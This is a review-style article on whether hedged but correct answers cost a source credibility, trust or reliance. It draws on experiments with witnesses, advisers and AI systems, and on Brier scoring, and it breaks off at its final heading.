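# Does a source lose credibility by being right but unsure? Evidence on hesitancy, trust and reliance

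## What is an underconfident correct answer, and what could it cost?

Two people are asked which family is the enemy of the Capulets. One says "the Montagues", and the other says "I'm not sure, but I think it's the Montagues". Both are right, but the second person has given a hesitant correct answer, meaning a right answer with low expressed confidence. Expressed confidence is how sure a source sounds or says it is, in words, numbers, tone or manner. "I'm not sure, but" is a hedge, which is wording that weakens a claim.

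Witnesses, doctors, weather forecasters and AI systems all give answers like the second one. Their listeners have to decide how much to believe the answer, what to think of the source and what to do next, usually before anyone knows whether the answer is right. Experiments measure how much hedging reduces trust and reliance, and whether the reduction lasts once the answer turns out to be correct.

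Experimenters can write confident and hesitant versions of the same answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, took eight answers to yes-or-no medical questions from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and showed them to participants as the output of a fictional search engine. One group saw answers that opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". For another group, half of the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the rest of the text stayed the same. Four of the eight answers were right and four were wrong, and the experimenters chose at random which ones to hedge, so the study included both confident and hesitant versions of right and wrong answers.

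| | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | The user accepts a true answer | Confident error: the user may accept a false answer |
| Hesitant | Hesitant correct answer: the user may go looking for an answer already in hand | The user has a warning and can look elsewhere |

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) use the same grid in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* for an AI system that states its confidence as a percentage. They call the confident error and the hesitant correct answer "miscalibrated". The term is convenient shorthand, though strictly speaking a single answer given at 60% can't be miscalibrated.

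### Calibration takes many answers

Calibration is the match, over many answers, between expressed confidence and the share that are right. Take 100 answers that a source gives at 60% confidence. If 60 of them are right, the source is calibrated. If 90 are right, it is underconfident, and if only 40 are right, it is overconfident. (Luck alone could easily move a calibrated source's tally to anywhere between 50 and 70, but not to 90.)

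The calibrated source in this example gave 60 hesitant correct answers, because calibration requires about 60% of its "60%" answers to be right. One hesitant correct answer is therefore only weak evidence that a source is underconfident. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the source is calibrated at 60% or that 90% of its "60%" answers are right. One right answer changes the odds of underconfidence from 1:1 to 0.9:0.6, which raises its probability from 50% to 60%. After ten right answers in a row, the odds are about 58 to 1.

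Measuring calibration properly takes roughly 200 answers at each level of confidence, according to Luna and Martín-Luengo (2012) in *Confidence–Accuracy Calibration with General Knowledge and Eyewitness Memory Cued Recall Questions*. They showed 53 psychology students a three-minute film of a bank robbery, then asked 40 general knowledge questions, including one about the Capulets, and 40 questions about the film. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Even with that many answers, the researchers had to merge eleven confidence levels into six to get enough in each. The students were slightly underconfident at the low end of the scale and overconfident at the high end, substantially so about the film. Underconfidence is therefore not always a trait of a source, because it can depend on how sure the source feels about a given answer.

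### What a scoring rule does with one answer

It is still possible to score a single answer. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a penalty for weather forecasts that has since become a standard measure. In its common modern form, for an answer that is either right or wrong, the penalty is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated confidence and *o* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A right answer at 60% confidence costs (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and a right answer at 95% costs 0.0025. For wrong answers the penalties are 0.36 at 60% and 0.9025 at 95%. (Brier's original formula counts both possible outcomes, which doubles all of these figures and gives a range from 0 to 2.)

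So the rule charges the hesitant correct answer 64 times as much as the confident one. This looks like an argument for always sounding sure, but it isn't, because the source has to state its confidence before it knows the outcome. If its true chance of being right is *q*, its average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on what the source says. The term before it is zero only when *p* = *q*, so the source does best by stating its real chance of being right. A source that is right 60% of the time averages 0.24 if it says 60%, and about 0.36 if it says 95%. Brier remarks that a forecaster who claims certainty without the skill to back it "is fooling nobody but himself". Underconfidence also worsens the score. A source that is right 90% of the time averages 0.18 if it keeps saying 60%, twice the 0.09 it would get by saying 90%.

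Brier also gives an example where calibration isn't enough. It rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which varied, scored 0.19. An honest "60%" carries less information than an honest "95%", so a listener who gives it less credit isn't necessarily being unfair.

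### Four costs that are easy to confuse

The claim that hesitancy hurts a source could mean several things, and a study can find one of them without the others.

| Possible cost | What a study has to compare | Must participants learn that the answer was right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lower rating before the outcome is known | Ratings of the hesitant and the confident version | No |
| Less credit once the answer is confirmed | The same ratings, after confirmation | Yes |
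| A lasting loss of trust | How people treat the source's later answers | Yes |
| Correct answers that go unused | How often people adopt right answers from each version | No |

The confidence heuristic, the habit of treating a source's confidence as a sign that it is right, would lead listeners to rate a hesitant answer lower before the outcome is known. This habit works well with a calibrated source, whose 60% answers deserve less belief than its 95% answers. Some loss of credit after the answer is confirmed is also defensible, because Brier's rule gives a correct answer at 60% a worse score than one at 95%. But under that rule the hesitant correct answer still scores better than a wrong answer at either level of confidence, so a listener who treats it as a kind of failure has gone too far.

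A lasting loss of trust is harder to justify. A right answer is evidence, however weak, that the source knows its subject. But after a long run of right answers given at 60% confidence, a listener could reasonably come to doubt the stated confidence. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked separately about trust in an AI's confidence scores, its predictions and its overall capability. Many trust scales give only one overall score, so a drop could mean that people doubt either the source's knowledge or its ability to judge how much it knows.

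Ignoring a correct answer harms the listener more than the source. Researchers call rejecting correct advice disuse and accepting wrong advice misuse. Hedging can greatly reduce how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports 88% reliance on answers that began "I'm sure it's" and 4% on those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Whether a drop like that does harm depends on how often the hedged answers are right and what else the listener can rely on.

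### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

Credibility is how believable people rate a source or its statement. Trust is their stated attitude towards the source, usually measured on a rating scale. Reliance is whether they adopt, check or ignore the answer. Researchers don't use these terms consistently, and some use "trust" for a measure of behaviour.

One such measure, the weight of advice, is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first guess and the advice (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*). Someone who guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1840, hears "1870" from an adviser and settles on 1849 has moved 9 years out of 30, a weight of 0.3, which is about the average in such studies. The average can mislead, though, because a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time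 and adopts it completely the other 30% also averages 0.3.

Studies of automated aids suggest that trust and reliance are only weakly related, so it matters which one a study measures. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected correlations from earlier studies between people's trust ratings and their use of an aid. The weighted average was 0.15, so trust ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in use. That average is rough, because the individual correlations ran from −0.23 to 0.71 and some came from as few as six people. Most of these studies also concern alarms and control systems, not sources that hedge in words. A published review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), likewise found a low correlation across people. It also found that when experimenters made an aid more reliable, trust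 ratings rose twice as fast as use.

People's reliance on a source can rise or fall without a matching change in their trust. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people used an aid more when it was more reliable and less when it was less reliable, but their trust ratings stayed the same. Hedging had a similar effect in an experiment by Kim and colleagues. Participants agreed with 80.9% of the AI's answers when it never hedged and 74.8% when it hedged half of them in the first person, but they rated its trustworthiness almost equally, at 3.90 and 3.86 on a five-point scale. Their stated willingness to use the system did fall, from 3.25 to 2.91, so two trust scales in the same questionnaire can give different results. Li and colleagues compared two AI systems that were both right 70% of the time. Participants adopted 57.0% of the advice from the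 one that stated 70% confidence on average and 40.5% from the one that stated 60%, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly.

Part of the explanation is probably that a trust questionnaire measures trust in the source in general, while a decision to rely is about one answer. Someone can think well of an adviser who flags doubts and therefore check the answers the adviser flags. Kim and colleagues found that, among participants who saw first-person hedges, the share who reported doing their own internet search rose from 23.0% on plain answers to 34.1% on hedged ones. Reliance also depends on factors unrelated to the source, such as how much people trust their own judgment. In one of Patton's experiments, a simulated warehouse task, people used the automation more when they had high trust in it and low confidence in themselves.

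Self-reports are also not very accurate. In the medical experiment, participants said they had relied on reading the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the answers, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. (Some may have counted reading the titles.) People also may not draw the distinctions researchers want. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK judge an AI's assessments of skin lesions. For each case, they asked how much participants trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. Participants struggled to tell the three apart. A study that finds an effect on "credibility" and one that finds an effect on "trust" may therefore have measured the same impression.

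### Why feedback is necessary

*How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, sets out the usual theory of trust in machines as a loop in which people's perception of how the system performs shapes their trust, and their trust shapes how they rely on it. Without feedback on whether the answer was correct, people have little information about performance on which to base their trust. A participant who hears "I'm not sure, but" and never learns the outcome can react to the hedge, but not to the fact that the source was both right and unsure. Lost credit after confirmation and lasting loss of trust are both reactions to that fact.

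Kim and colleagues gave participants no feedback during the task, though participants could look things up themselves, and told them only at the end that some answers might have been wrong. The experiment can therefore provide evidence about ratings before the outcome is known and about unused answers, but not about the other two costs. The first experiment by Li and colleagues has the same limit. In their second, participants learned after each practice task whether the AI had been right, and trust in the underconfident AI was lower than in the first experiment. But the experimenters had also told them that the AI was underconfident, so the results can't show how much of the drop came from the feedback.

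Dhuliawala and colleagues showed participants 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. Participants decided whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision, and then learned whether they had decided correctly. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. One group saw ten ordinary answers, then five that were all correct but had confidence scores between 10% and 40%, then 45 more ordinary ones. A calibrated source with scores that low would get all five right about once in a thousand tries, so these participants had good evidence that the scores were too low. The 45 later questions make it possible to test whether the effect lasts.

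However, a participant who feels certain that the AI is wrong can also bet the full ten cents, so the size of the bet reflects how well people think they can judge whether the AI is right. This is closer to trust in its confidence scores than to trust in its answers.

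## How much does hesitancy cost before anyone knows who is right?

An adviser who sounds unsure can lose about a third of their influence when listeners cannot check the advice. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Participants then received a tip from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser named a ten-pound range and stated a confidence level that averaged 95% for some participants and 30% for others.

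One group of 131 people never learned whether the advice was right. They moved 93% of the way from their own estimate to the advice when the adviser sounded sure, and 60% when the adviser sounded unsure. They also rated the sure adviser more credible, 3.54 versus 3.20 on a five-point scale. Both differences are about half a standard deviation.

Some loss of influence is reasonable here. But with 14 possible bands, a random guess would be right only 7% of the time, so an adviser who is 30% sure is claiming about four times that accuracy.

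Half of the advisers were right about every photograph, and the other half were wrong every time, by at least two bands. Without feedback, this made no difference to their credibility (3.34 for the right ones and 3.40 for the wrong ones). The experiment therefore measures how much credibility advisers lose by being hesitant, regardless of whether they are right. Most experiments on confident witnesses and advisers do the same, because listeners rarely learn who was right.

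Hesitancy also makes people check. Sah and colleagues let another 126 participants buy feedback on the adviser's accuracy, at the price of one lottery ticket per photograph. Participants with an unsure adviser bought it 1.58 times out of five on average, and those with a sure adviser 0.63 times. Among people who bought none, the gap in influence was larger than before: they moved 83% of the way to the sure adviser's answer and 42% of the way to the unsure one's. (They chose not to buy, so they may have differed from the buyers in other ways.)

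A hesitant adviser can even make listeners less sure of an answer they already hold. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) reports experiments in which some advisers sounded uncertain although the evidence was clear. Participants often became less confident after hearing from such an adviser, even when the adviser agreed with them. This happened most consistently when the adviser was an expert and the participant had been much more confident than the expert.

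### When it makes sense to follow the surer speaker

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in 1995 using game theory. Two people want the same outcome but have different information. Each sounds as confident as their information warrants, and they go along with whoever sounds more confident. If both do this, the pair follows the better-informed person without having to compare evidence, which is useful when the evidence is hard to put into words, such as why a face looks familiar.

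In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested whether knowledge makes people more confident and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to pick a culprit from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-generated likeness of the kind that British police use, and couldn't see their partner's. In each pair, one likeness closely resembled the culprit and the other resembled nobody in the photographs more than anyone else. The partners talked for up to two minutes and then chose separately. They earned 40p each if both picked the culprit, 20p each if both picked the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

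In a pilot study, people who worked alone with a poor likeness picked the culprit 7% of the time. In the experiment, people with a poor likeness picked the culprit 60% of the time after talking to a partner who had a good one. People with a good likeness were right 73% of the time alone and 66% after the discussion, so some of them probably let a less informed partner talk them out of the right answer.

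The results for individual faces suggest that this happened mostly when people were hesitant about the right answer. For three of the eight good likenesses, people who picked the culprit when working alone were 78% to 82% confident on average. The share of people who were right rose from 84% alone to 91% after discussion. For the other five, those who picked the culprit were 59% to 68% confident on average, and the share of people who were right fell from 67% to 51%. This compares only eight faces, and the faces people were less sure about were also harder, so the partners may have had better counterarguments.

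A second experiment used an easier task, in which students decided which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. Again, one partner had better evidence. In 86% of trials both partners chose the answer that the better evidence supported, and in 8% both chose the other answer. Pulford and colleagues report a very large effect, almost four standard deviations. But with only two options, people often agree by chance. Judging by how often people were right alone, pairs who never spoke would have agreed on the right shape 48% of the time and on the wrong one 4% of the time. A fairer measure is the improvement among the less informed partners, who were right 53% of the time alone and at least 86% of the time after talking.

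A third experiment compared conversation in person with instant messages and found no significant difference, so listeners didn't need tone of voice or facial expressions to tell who knew more. Timing may have helped them, since the better-informed partner suggested an answer first in 73% of trials. People who suggested answers first more often were also more persuasive, whether their evidence was good or poor. Listeners may therefore treat a slow answer as hesitant even if it contains no hedge.

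These experiments show that the heuristic can work well, but they don't isolate the effect of confidence. Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence, and someone with better evidence can also give better reasons. The payments also rewarded agreement, so a partner who didn't know the answer had little to lose by agreeing. Sah and colleagues point out a related problem with Sniezek and Van Swol's 2001 experiments on advisers. Those advisers expressed the confidence they felt, which tended to match their accuracy. They also earned money when the listener got the answer right, and the listeners knew this. Following the more confident adviser is sensible under those conditions.

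### When confidence stops tracking knowledge

People also favour overconfident sources. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three. The adviser's confidence made them think the adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right about more of the stocks.

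The students' reaction is harder to defend than the discount in the weight-guessing experiment, where listeners gave less weight to an adviser who claimed to know less. The students thought less of the moderate adviser for being moderate, even though that adviser's figures were the better guide to what would happen.

Confidence can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge. The Psychonomic Society's *The dark side of easy questions* describes experiments in which Michael and Garry showed people a film of a staged crime and asked 30 questions about it. Some got the easy questions first and others the hard ones. Both groups answered about 20 correctly, but those who began with the hard questions ended up less confident in their memory. Other participants, acting as jurors, then read the witnesses' average answers and confidence ratings. Their estimates of how many answers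 were right differed by more than 10%, in favour of the witnesses who had started with the easy questions.

The heuristic is most obviously unreliable when the speaker gains by exaggerating. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for another five years. The dealer may well know more than the customer, but a sensible customer ignores the confidence because their interests differ. Many professional advisers also earn money when clients follow their advice, whether or not it is correct. Listeners don't seem to adjust for this enough. *Trust is a two way street* reviews research in which people inferred accuracy from confidence even when advisers exaggerated their confidence to gain influence.

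Personality can have the same effect without any financial motive. In the third experiment by Pulford and colleagues, people with poor evidence were more likely to persuade their partner if they rated themselves as dominant and scored low on openness. Among people with good evidence, personality made no measurable difference.

### Hedging in the witness box

Courtroom research began with the way real witnesses talk. For *The Power of Language*, Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) recorded more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham, North Carolina, and noticed a style they called "powerless". It combines hedges such as "I think" and "sort of" with filler sounds, polite forms such as "sir", a questioning intonation, and frequent use of words like "very" and "definitely". A witness who spoke this way might answer "Yes, I guess I do" when asked whether they knew their way around town. Poor and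 less educated witnesses used the style most, and women used it more than men.

To test its effect, Conley and colleagues had actors record testimony from a real trial in both styles. They recorded each style twice, once with a woman as the witness and once with a man. The witness had been in an ambulance that collided with a car, and the patient had died soon afterwards. Each of 96 students heard one recording and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

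| Was the witness … | Woman, powerful style | Woman, powerless style | Man, powerful style | Man, powerless style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| convincing? | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| telling the truth? | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| competent? | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| intelligent? | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| trustworthy? | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

The facts were the same in every recording, but the powerless style lowered every rating. Ratings of competence and intelligence fell more than ratings of trustworthiness, so students seem to have doubted the witness's ability more than the witness's honesty. Nearly all of the ratings stayed above zero, though, so the students still believed the hesitant witness, but less strongly.

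The recordings behind the table differed in too many ways to show the effect of hedging alone. The woman's powerless version had 22 hedges, 73 hesitations and 35 intensifiers, compared with 2, 13 and 0 in the powerful version, and it ran two minutes longer. Listeners may also have associated the style with people of low social standing and rated the witness lower for that reason. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) describes a simulated trial that varied hedges and hesitations separately. Speakers who used few of either came across as the most authoritative and attractive, and the two features also affected whether listeners thought the defendant was guilty.

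*Expertise in your midst* reports an experiment on experts who shared their knowledge with others. High-status experts had more influence when they spoke powerfully, but low-status experts had more influence when they used the less powerful style. This was partly because people liked experts better when their style matched their status.

### Moderate confidence sometimes beats certainty

In *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009) found that the most confident expert witness was not always the most credible. They filmed actors as a prosecution expert who testifies that a convicted murderer is likely to be violent again. The low-confidence expert had a quivering voice, stumbled over words and asked the lawyer to repeat questions. The medium-confidence expert spoke calmly and was "reasonably certain". The high-confidence expert spoke loudly and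 fast, leaned forward and was "certain". The analysis covered 299 students, who each watched one version.

The students found the medium-confidence expert the most credible, but only by about a third of a standard deviation over the high-confidence expert. The low-confidence expert was far behind both. The students saw the medium- and high-confidence experts as about equally confident, even though participants in a pilot study could tell them apart, so the high-confidence expert probably didn't lose credibility by seeming too sure. The students found this expert less likeable and less trustworthy than the medium-confidence one, but not significantly less knowledgeable, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the expert's manner came across as cocky.

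The low-confidence expert is an equally poor test of honest doubt, because the actors played low confidence as nervousness. Nobody in the experiment calmly said that the evidence was weak. The medium expert came closest to doing so, since "reasonably certain" is a mild hedge, and this expert did best. A composed speaker can apparently admit a little doubt without losing credibility.

Some listeners go further and distrust very high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters were more expert, unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. This pattern appeared in forecasts about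 finance, products and sports.

Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. A forecaster could lower their average confidence and still gain credibility, as long as the variation increased. This makes sense because varied confidence suggests that a forecaster can tell which predictions are more certain, the same ability that made Brier's varied rain forecasts better than a constant 30%. An experiment with a single hedged answer may therefore overstate how much credibility a source loses by hedging when people hear from it repeatedly.

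### Do listeners correct for exaggeration?

If most people exaggerate, listeners should discount every confident claim, which puts honest speakers at a disadvantage. Chris Dawson and David de Meza develop this argument in *Talking the Talk, Not Walking the Walk*, a *Psychological Review* paper about why overconfidence evolved. The University of Bath quotes de Meza as saying that "unless you are overconfident, you will be underestimated".

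Suppose, to simplify, that people with ability *q* present it as *q* + *b*, where *b* is the usual exaggeration. Listeners learn to subtract *b*, so they judge the typical speaker correctly but give someone who honestly reports *q* credit for only *q* − *b*. If the usual exaggeration is 15 points, they treat an honest 70% as 55%.

This raises the problem of why people don't exaggerate without limit, which would make confidence worthless as a signal. Dawson and de Meza's answer depends on several assumptions:

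- Listeners can't observe ability directly.
- Inflated self-belief is costly, because it leads to bad decisions and excessive risks, but it costs able people less because their mistakes are fewer or less damaging.
- Able people also gain more from confidence. It wins them opportunities, and their ability then lets them succeed.
- People's caution about losses limits the damage from overconfidence without removing it, and others mostly don't see this caution.

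They also build on the biologist Robert Trivers's older idea that people persuade best when they believe their own exaggerations, because deliberate bluffers give themselves away through signs such as nervousness. Under these conditions the most able people can sustain the most self-belief, so confidence still indicates ability even though almost everyone is overconfident.

The theory is about people's lasting beliefs in their own ability, and it applies less well to a single answer. Someone who says "definitely" instead of "probably" about a fact risks very little unless somebody checks, and without a penalty for exaggerating, confidence stops being a reliable signal. The argument also requires listeners to discount what they hear, and the evidence for this is mixed. In the weight-guessing experiment, people without feedback moved 93% of the way towards advisers who were about 95% sure,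 so they can have discounted the advice only slightly. They were more guarded when rating credibility, giving confident advisers who were always right 3.54, compared with 4.41 from people who could see that the advisers were right.

In *Psychological and Behavioral Consequences of Confidence in Knowledge*, Parker, Somerville and colleagues (2025) collected more than 10,000 descriptions of what follows from different kinds of confidence. Members of the public distinguished sharply between high confidence, which they described positively, and overconfidence, which they described negatively. They made little distinction between low confidence and underconfidence, and saw both as bad. People who think this way may lower their opinion of a speaker who is too sure, but they are unlikely to raise it for one who is too modest.

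## What happens when the hesitant source turns out to be right?

When people learn that a hesitant witness was right, their opinion of the witness generally stays about the same or rises. But it can rise more for a witness who sounded sure of the same fact, so the hesitant witness may fall further behind.

### What a mistake does to a confident witness

Research on this question began with witnesses who were wrong. For *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted uncertainty. In half the versions, the witness made a mistake, saying that the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

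Jarrett (2007) reports in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* that students found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one when the witness made no mistake, but less credible when the witness made one. A prosecution witness who was uncertain and wrong was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as one who was confident and made no mistake. But only about a dozen students read each version, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference in verdicts.

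In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and a hesitant one. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant one more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, so participants were using it to judge how far to trust the rest of the testimony.

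MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, then looked at excusable mistakes. In one experiment, 105 people again compared a confident and a hesitant witness to an accident. The confident witness lost credibility after an error but regained it when participants learned the error was understandable. MacCoun and colleagues concluded that credibility depends on whether witnesses had good reason to believe what they said. In their view, people assume that confidence indicates accuracy until they see evidence against it.

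Like Dhuliawala and colleagues, these researchers apply the word "calibration" to single statements, so a hesitant correct answer counts as poorly calibrated and should lower the witness's credibility. But the 2007 experiments tested only how errors affect credibility. Their hesitant witnesses either made a mistake or were never caught in one, which is weaker than being proved right.

Sah and colleagues point out that this early work concentrated on overconfident people. They mention one exception, a 2011 paper by Tenney and Spellman, in which people who judged their own knowledge accurately made a better impression than modest people. But the modest people were also confident when they were wrong, so their modesty may not explain the worse impression they made.

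### When both witnesses are right

In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) studied a case in which a hesitant witness's answer was confirmed. They had 109 people, recruited online, read two witnesses' statements about a car accident. The witnesses disagreed about which car was at fault but identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars. One witness was confident about everything, while the other was confident about the accident and the weather but unsure about the passenger.

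Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose which statement they believed. They answered the same questions again after learning that both witnesses had been right about the weather and the passenger. They answered a third time after learning that security camera footage showed the passenger with his back turned the whole time. Neither witness could have seen his face, so both had been right by luck.

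Another 108 people read the same statements but learned that both witnesses had named the wrong man. Finally, they read that the real passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver, so the mistake was easy to make.

| | Confident witness | Hesitant witness | Share who believed the confident witness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both right about the passenger** | | | |
| Before any feedback | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
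| After learning that both were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| After learning that neither saw his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |
| **Both wrong about the passenger** | | | |
| Before any feedback | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| After learning that both were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| After learning about the twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |

When participants learned that both witnesses were right, the gap between the witnesses' ratings grew from 0.39 to 0.69 points, because the confident witness gained 0.37 and the hesitant witness only 0.07. The hesitant witness's gain could easily be chance. If people's first and second ratings were moderately correlated, the margin of error on that gain is about 0.2 points either way, so the experiment rules out a large loss for the hesitant witness but not a small one.

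The hesitant witness hardly benefited from being right. His rating rose from 4.03 to 4.10 in the group that learned he had named the right man, and from 3.79 to 4.10 in the group that learned he had named the wrong one. The identical final ratings are partly a coincidence, because the groups' first ratings differed even though they had read the same thing. The 0.31 rise in the second group was statistically significant. Participants may have given him credit for doubting a false identification. He probably also looked better by comparison with the confident witness, whose rating had just fallen by 1.71 points.

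The hesitant witness did worse when participants had to choose between the two statements. Before feedback, 38 of the 109 participants believed him. After learning that both witnesses were right about the passenger, only 28 did. When people have to choose between two sources, one can lose support because the other has gained credibility, even if their opinion of the first hasn't changed.

The witnesses agreed about the passenger but disagreed about which car was at fault. Both sounded sure about fault, and participants got no feedback on it. Some people may therefore have trusted the hesitant witness less about fault because he had been unsure about the passenger, even after his account of the passenger was confirmed. But the shift was only ten people, and Pozzi and Mazzarella tested for changes across all three stages, not for this step alone.

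The camera footage reversed the order. The confident witness dropped to 3.43, below the hesitant one at 3.94, although both had named the right man. He was also rated lower than the confident witness in the other group, who had named the wrong man but had a good excuse (4.07). Pozzi and Mazzarella conclude that people care more about whether confidence matches the evidence than about whether the answer is right.

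The hesitant witness's average stayed between 3.79 and 4.10, whatever participants learned. Pozzi and Mazzarella suggest that he had less to lose because he never committed himself to the identification. Hesitancy kept him from earning the extra credit for being right, but it also protected him when participants learned that he had been wrong or had seen too little.

Their results for excusable errors favoured confidence slightly less than those from 2008. In 2008, the confident witness fully regained his credibility and ended up more credible than the hesitant one. This time he remained slightly less credible than at the start and ended up about as credible as the hesitant witness, though 63% of participants again believed him.

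### The underconfident witness nobody tested

In the group where both witnesses were right, the hesitant witness had good reason to be unsure, because he hadn't seen the passenger's face. No participant read about a witness who had a clear view, doubted himself anyway and was right. That would be the clearest case of too little confidence, and people might judge it more harshly. The closest case is the hesitant witness in the other group, who had seen a face that matched the passenger's exactly. His rating didn't drop significantly when participants learned this (4.10 to 3.94), but he was wrong, so his caution turned out to be useful.

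The results also all come from one short story about two men, whom participants always compared side by side. This probably makes people notice differences in confidence that they would overlook if they consulted one source alone. The courtroom setting may matter too, because accuracy and evidence are especially important there, as Pozzi and Mazzarella note.

The story also gave the hesitant witness some advantages. He was unsure about only one detail, and a confident witness had named the same man. He was also sure about the weather and right about it, which showed that he could tell what he knew from what he didn't. Palmeira and Heath found that forecasters seem more expert when their confidence varies, which suggests that this helped him. A witness who hedged every statement might do worse.

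### Advisers who are right five times in a row

The weight-guessing experiments by Sah and colleagues avoid some of these problems. Each participant had only one adviser, who was about 95% or about 30% sure of every answer. In the first experiment, 184 people learned the true weight after each of five photographs. Among those whose adviser was right every time, confident advisers averaged 4.00 out of 5 for credibility and hesitant ones 3.67, a significant difference.

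Sah and colleagues suggest that participants may have put the hesitant adviser's success down to luck. Luck could reasonably explain one right answer, but an adviser who really had a 30% chance of being right each time would get five out of five right only about once in 400 sets of five.

The second experiment included a group of 120 who also got free feedback. Of the two advisers who were always right, the confident one scored 4.41 and the hesitant one 4.27, which wasn't a significant difference. The two experiments don't really conflict, since chance could explain why the gap was 0.33 in one and 0.14 in the other. An average that gives more weight to the more precise result puts the gap at about a quarter of a point, with a margin of error almost as large. So hesitancy probably lowers a source's credibility a little, even after repeated proof that the source was right.

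But these hesitant advisers, unlike the hesitant witness, gained a lot from being right. They scored 1.07 points higher with feedback than without it, compared with 0.87 points for confident advisers. The simplest explanation is that participants had more evidence about the adviser than about the witness. They saw the adviser get five answers right on the subject they needed help with, while the witness was right about one passenger and the weather.

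Feedback had an even bigger effect on how much people used the advice. With feedback, participants moved 72% of the way to a confident adviser's answer and 63% of the way to a hesitant one's. That gap was about a quarter of the gap without feedback and wasn't significant. In the first experiment, people moved slightly further towards hesitant advisers' answers (71%) than confident advisers' (67%). These averages include advisers who were always wrong. Accuracy mattered more than confidence. In both experiments, people moved more than 80% of the way towards advisers who were right and a little over half of the way towards those who were wrong.

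The first experiment also tested whether a record of hesitancy affects later advice. After the five photographs with feedback, participants saw five more without it. For these, the adviser gave a weight range but did not say how sure they were. Much as before, participants followed advisers who had been right, and the advisers' earlier confidence made no significant difference. This is good evidence against a lasting loss of influence, at least when the source stops hedging. Participants might have responded differently if the adviser had again claimed to be only "30% sure".

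Hesitant sources may get more chances to prove themselves, since participants were more willing to pay for feedback on them than on confident sources. Among participants who bought feedback, confident and hesitant advisers had almost the same influence (67% and 68%).

For advisers who were wrong, hesitancy was an advantage. They scored 2.84 in the first experiment and 2.98 in the second, compared with 2.23 and 2.39 for confident advisers who were wrong. Hesitancy therefore cost advisers about 0.26 points when they were right and saved them about 0.60 when they were wrong. If a source is right with probability *q*, the cost and the saving balance when

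0.26*q* = 0.60(1 − *q*)

which gives *q* ≈ 0.70. The witness ratings, where the gap was 0.69 points when both were right and 1.43 when both were wrong, put the balance at 0.67. By this rough calculation, sounding sure improves a source's average rating only if it is right more than about two thirds of the time. The figure is only a guide, because it treats five answers by an adviser as if they were one. It also assumes that listeners always find out who was right.

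### When confidence keeps its advantage

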